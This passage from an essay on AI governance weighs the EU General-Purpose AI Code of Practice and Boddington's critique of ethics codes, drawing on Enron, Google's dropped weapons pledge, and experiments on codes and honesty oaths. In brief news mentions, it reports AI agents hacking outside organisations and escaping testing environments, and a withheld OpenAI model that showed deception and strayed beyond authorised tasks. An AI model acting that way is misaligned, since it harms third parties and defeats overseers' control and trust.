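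The link between the commitment and the penalty is indirect. A company that breaks Commitment 1 may still try to prove by other means that it has obeyed the law, and the Code's drafters state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Even so, a company that ignores the commitment has to explain itself to a regulator that can fine it. Signing the Asilomar principles never required anyone to do this.

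The Code also makes Asilomar's Principle 7 more practical. Its drafters point out that information about the causes of an accident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten before the company learns of the accident. Companies therefore need to keep records before incidents happen. These records won't fully explain how a model works internally, but they give investigators some evidence. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that signatories face deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as major disruption to critical infrastructure.

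Some of the vagueness has survived, though. Under Commitment 1, companies must keep risks "acceptable", and each company proposes its own criteria for what that means. This looks a lot like the problem with "unreasonably" in Principle 13, but here a company must write down its definition, justify it and show it to the AI Office, so people who disagree about how much risk is too much have a specific answer to argue about.

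The Code supports the reply to Mittelstadt on safety, where a law and a regulator back the text. It gives less support on other subjects. For example, it has no chapter on sharing wealth, and it doesn't settle whether cultural diversity should give way to individual rights. It also doesn't prove that earlier principles were necessary, since legislators might have written the AI Act without them.

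You can't tell from reading the Code whether anyone follows it. A company could submit an excellent framework and ignore it in daily work, and only inspections, internal records or staff testimony would expose this. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and expected companies to have signed the Code or found another way to comply.

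After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, Euronews's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could begin that month. By signing the Code, both companies recognised that developers should manage serious risks before release as well as after it. If the Act turns out not to cover these incidents, no fine will back that promise in the cases where it mattered most.

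## What case histories and experiments show about codes and conduct

A company can sign a code and quote it in speeches without changing its conduct. In *Codes of Professional Ethics* (2017), the fourth chapter of her book, Boddington argues that a code is only as good as the institution behind it, and that some codes make matters worse. She relies on historical cases and psychology experiments. The experiments need closer checking than the cases because most of them were not about codes.

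### Good codes in bad institutions

Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, had an inspiring code of ethics. Tens of thousands of people lost their livelihoods when the company collapsed through massive mismanagement, according to the University of Oxford project page. Boddington imagines such companies' codes hanging untouched in a golden frame on the wall of the chief executive's penthouse office.

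Enron's directors formally waived the code's rule on conflicts of interest so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with the company. Those partnerships helped to hide Enron's losses. Clearer wording would not have stopped the directors, because they knew the rule when they waived it. Enron needed somebody with both the power and a reason to refuse the exception.

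Boddington therefore wants both formal procedures, such as whistleblower protection, and a working culture that takes the stated values seriously. Procedures alone may not achieve much. She cites research showing that whistleblowers often fear poor treatment, and sometimes suffer retaliation, even where the law and their profession protect them.

In Germany the failure went far beyond a single organisation. In 1931 the Reich Minister of the Interior issued guidelines on new treatments and experiments on human beings. Doctors had to distinguish research that might help the patient from research that would not, obtain clear and informed consent, and record it in writing. The guidelines also set out who was responsible and prohibited experiments on the dying. Within a few years, doctors who were fully aware of the guidelines took part in some of the worst medical atrocities in history. Boddington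 concludes that social and political forces can undermine even the best code. A well-run hospital would have offered patients little protection once the government had turned against them.

Both cases show that a well-written code isn't enough to prevent terrible outcomes. They can't show how much difference codes usually make, because Boddington chose them for those outcomes. Measuring that would also require counting the times an employee cited a rule to refuse a bad instruction and nothing newsworthy happened.

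### How a code can do harm

An ignored code is useless, but Boddington thinks a code people pay attention to can also cause trouble, for instance when they keep to its letter and defeat its purpose. Some researchers look for a compliant ethics board or run their trials in countries with looser standards. She has some sympathy for them where the rules are unduly strict. After the thalidomide scandal, in which a drug taken during pregnancy caused severe birth defects, new restrictions made research on pregnant women harder and kept the drug from patients who had little or no chance of becoming pregnant.

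Box-ticking is a related problem. Some hospital staff talk about "consenting the patient", as if consent were a procedure done to someone. The signature on the consent form was originally evidence that the patient understood the treatment and agreed to it. Once staff treat the signature as the goal, they can collect it from a patient who doesn't understand the treatment.

A code may also encourage people to think that ethics is somebody else's job. Boddington worries that appointing a "Chief Values Officer" could have this effect, depending on how the organisation uses the role. But she accepts that large, scattered research teams can lose track of responsibility if nobody is assigned it. The sensible compromise is probably an officer who checks that engineers have thought about a problem and sends it back to them if they haven't.

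Her deeper objection, which she also makes to machines with built-in ethics, is that nobody can hand over moral judgement. For Kantians and virtue ethicists, acting well includes making the judgement yourself and for the right reasons. She also appeals to the Nuremberg trials, where "I was only following orders" failed as an excuse. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, could in principle accept delegation if it worked, but they would still have a practical reason to worry, because the values officer will see only a fraction of a large company's decisions.

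Boddington quotes a warning from Bowden and Surma, who studied codes as texts, that staff often hear a code as the voice of an outside authority and try to avoid attention so they won't be punished. This is awkward for her because she thinks codes need penalties. If a company punishes every admitted mistake, staff will report fewer of them, but if it never punishes anyone, they have little reason to take the code seriously. She doesn't settle how to balance these risks.

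Finally, organisations may use codes for display. Boddington writes of "ethical display behaviour", and of regulation that calms the public without dealing with what worried them. Critics of the AI industry now call much of this ethics-washing, which means using ethical statements to look good or ward off regulation without changing conduct. Her description is broader, since officials may calm the public sincerely. An accusation of ethics-washing usually implies a bad motive, which outsiders can rarely prove. They can more easily ask what the organisation gave up, or spent money on, because of its code. Even that can be unfair to a company that already behaved well and had nothing to change.

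### Limits that move

Boddington also worries that firm limits can weaken over time. She calls this the "boiling frogs" problem, after the story (probably false, she notes) that a frog will stay in a pan of water if the heat rises slowly enough. Regulators set a limit that the public accepts, people get used to the technology, and a series of small changes leads to rules that nobody would have accepted at the start. Her example is choosing the sex of an embryo for social reasons. About 30 years before she wrote, the consensus in the UK was that the country would never even consider it, but policymakers have since considered it.

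Boddington leaves open whether that was progress. People may relax a rule because the harm they feared never happened, and many reforms that now seem obviously right would once have shocked almost everyone. The distance between the old rule and the new one therefore doesn't show that anything went wrong. To judge the change, we need to know whether people gave good reasons at each step and whether anyone remembered the reasons for the original limit. Boddington recommends keeping records, which would help most where high staff turnover leaves few people who remember, and inviting sceptics into the discussion.

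In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on aims including national security. The new principles still mentioned international law and human rights.

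Google's deletion of the list fits Boddington's observation that people who draw "lines in the sand" often reconsider them later. It also supports her point about institutions, since Google had written the pledge itself and needed nobody else's permission to drop it. The comparison to a frog in slowly heating water fits poorly, because Google deleted the list all at once and in public. Its business may have changed more gradually. In 2022 it became one of four companies to share a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, which the 2018 principles allowed because they ruled out weapons but not military customers. Contracts like that could have made it easier to drop the pledge, but this is a guess.

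OpenAI's decision to hold back its GPT-6.1 Astra model is evidence on the other side. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. On this account, the company kept to its own standard even though that meant giving up a planned release.

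A release standard differs from a code of ethics, however, because it applies to a product, and the test results feed into one decision that a known group of people must make by a certain date. Most clauses in a code of ethics aren't tied to a decision like that. OpenAI also had selfish reasons for caution, because customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Google's pledge, by contrast, was an obstacle to work that customers were willing to pay for. I expect limits that also serve a company's own interests to last longer, though two cases can't establish that.

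### Does moral talk make misconduct easier?

Boddington claims that expressing a moral sentiment can make people less likely to act on it. She bases this on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. In the best-known version, about two-thirds continued to the maximum of 450 volts. By her account, voicing doubts let volunteers keep thinking of themselves as good people, which made it easier to continue giving shocks.

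This is a fair report of what Milgram thought. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974) he described dissent as a way of relieving tension that let volunteers oppose the shocks aloud while still delivering them. But he never assigned some volunteers to object and others to stay silent, so he couldn't measure whether objecting made anyone go further. He also described dissent as a stage on the way to outright refusal, so protest might replace disobedience in some people and lead to it in others. The experiments tested obedience to a man in the room, which is only a distant analogy for signing a code.

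Her other example, which is closer to corporate life, is Castilla and Benard's (2010) *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*. It reports three experiments with a total of 445 participants who had managerial experience. They read about a fictitious company and recommended bonuses, promotions and dismissals for its employees. The researchers varied the employees' gender and whether the company's core values emphasised merit. In all three experiments, when the core values emphasised merit, participants gave a man a larger bonus than an equally qualified woman.

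WAPPP Wire's *achieving meritocracy in workplace* (2016) reports that men received bonuses of about $420 and women $374 when the company stressed merit. When the company left bonuses to the manager's discretion, men received $401 and women $399, a difference that was not statistically significant. Female participants favoured men as often as male participants did, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Castilla works.

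Castilla and Benard suggest that talk of merit may make managers feel objective and so check themselves less, but they didn't test this explanation. They cite earlier experiments in which people who had just had the chance to reject sexist statements were more likely to recommend a man for a job. Boddington's summary is a little too broad, because she writes about institutions that promote meritocracy, while the participants were individuals making decisions about an imaginary institution. The results are still relevant to high-level principles, which are much like a statement of company values. They don't show that a code with specific duties and penalties would have the same effect.

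### A code tested on software developers

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a professional code directly in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer, and gave each of them 11 dilemmas, drawn mostly from online forums and an earlier study. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to reduce their emissions only during official tests.

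The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to read that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) was the backbone of the company's culture. These participants saw a short version of the code and had a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

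*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites this result as evidence that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. The control group had also read a message about ethics, so the comparison shows only what the code added to a general reminder. Participants reported what they would do, choosing between two actions or "unsure", and faced no consequences.

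The study was also small, with 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other. The groups' answers to a yes-or-no question would have to differ by roughly 19 percentage points to be statistically significant by the usual test, and by more after the researchers' correction for making 11 comparisons. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have revealed an effect. They also cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant difference.

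Boddington could accept the result, since she never expected the text of a code to do much without an institution to support it. But the experiment doesn't confirm her view. To do that, researchers would need to compare participants given only the text with participants given a code supported by training, leadership and penalties.

When asked whether they recognised any news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had been willing to write the cheating software, while some of the other students had. The researchers suggest that well-known cases might influence developers more than codes do. However, they hadn't assigned anyone to learn about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

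### Honesty oaths

Boddington warns that easily signed declarations of ethical intent may have no effect, and may give people an inflated view of their own character. The best evidence against her comes from *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), which tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then reported their income and paid a 35% tax on the amount they reported. The tax went to the Red Cross, and participants could keep more money by underreporting.

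People who took no oath declared 82.3% of their income on average, compared with 86.2% among those offered one. Ten of the 21 oaths produced a statistically significant improvement of 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath, which referred specifically to reporting income from the sorting task, reduced the share of people who underreported from 31.3% to 18.5% and nearly halved the tax lost. An experiment the size of McNamara's would probably have missed even that effect.

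None of the oaths lowered average honesty, so the trial doesn't support the idea that signing makes people behave worse. Her weaker claim, that some declarations do nothing, has more support. Oaths about trust and empathy had little effect, as did one that began "I am an honest person". This seems to support her preference for concrete rules over lofty ones. But no oath did significantly better than a plain promise to provide honest information after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, so the advantage of specific wording is still uncertain.

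Other research also points to a modest benefit. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, of oaths, pledges and honour codes. It found a small average improvement in honesty, which shrank by up to half after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, offering an oath reduced the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.070). *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small benefit overall, but in one of its studies the oath increased dishonesty. This gives some support to Boddington's worry that declarations can backfire, though backfiring looks uncommon.

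This evidence applies to codes of ethics only by analogy. Participants in the tax game earned an average of 49 pence, and everyone knew what an honest answer was. Engineers deciding whether a model is safe enough to release have much more at stake and may honestly disagree. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes the game as a good guide to how people pay real taxes, but Zickfeld and colleagues are more cautious about extending their results beyond the experiment.

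Timing is another difference. Participants who took the oath just before reporting their income declared about 5 percentage points more of it than people who took none. Those who took it before the sorting task, which lasted two minutes at most, declared less than 3 points more. The researchers considered this difference too small to matter much. But if an oath can lose some of its effect in a few minutes, a code that an engineer signs on the first day of a job may have very little effect a year later. Many Co-Authors' *Living #24* also records that Kristal and colleagues (2020) found no significant difference between signing a statement of honesty before filling in a form and signing it afterwards.

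Zickfeld told Aarhus University that oaths might help reduce employee theft or lying in job interviews, but that this needs further study. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a short declaration at the moment of decision. Before a release, an engineer would confirm that a particular test took place and that the report includes every failure. This would be closer to the successful oaths than a general promise to benefit humanity, and a company could check whether it was true.
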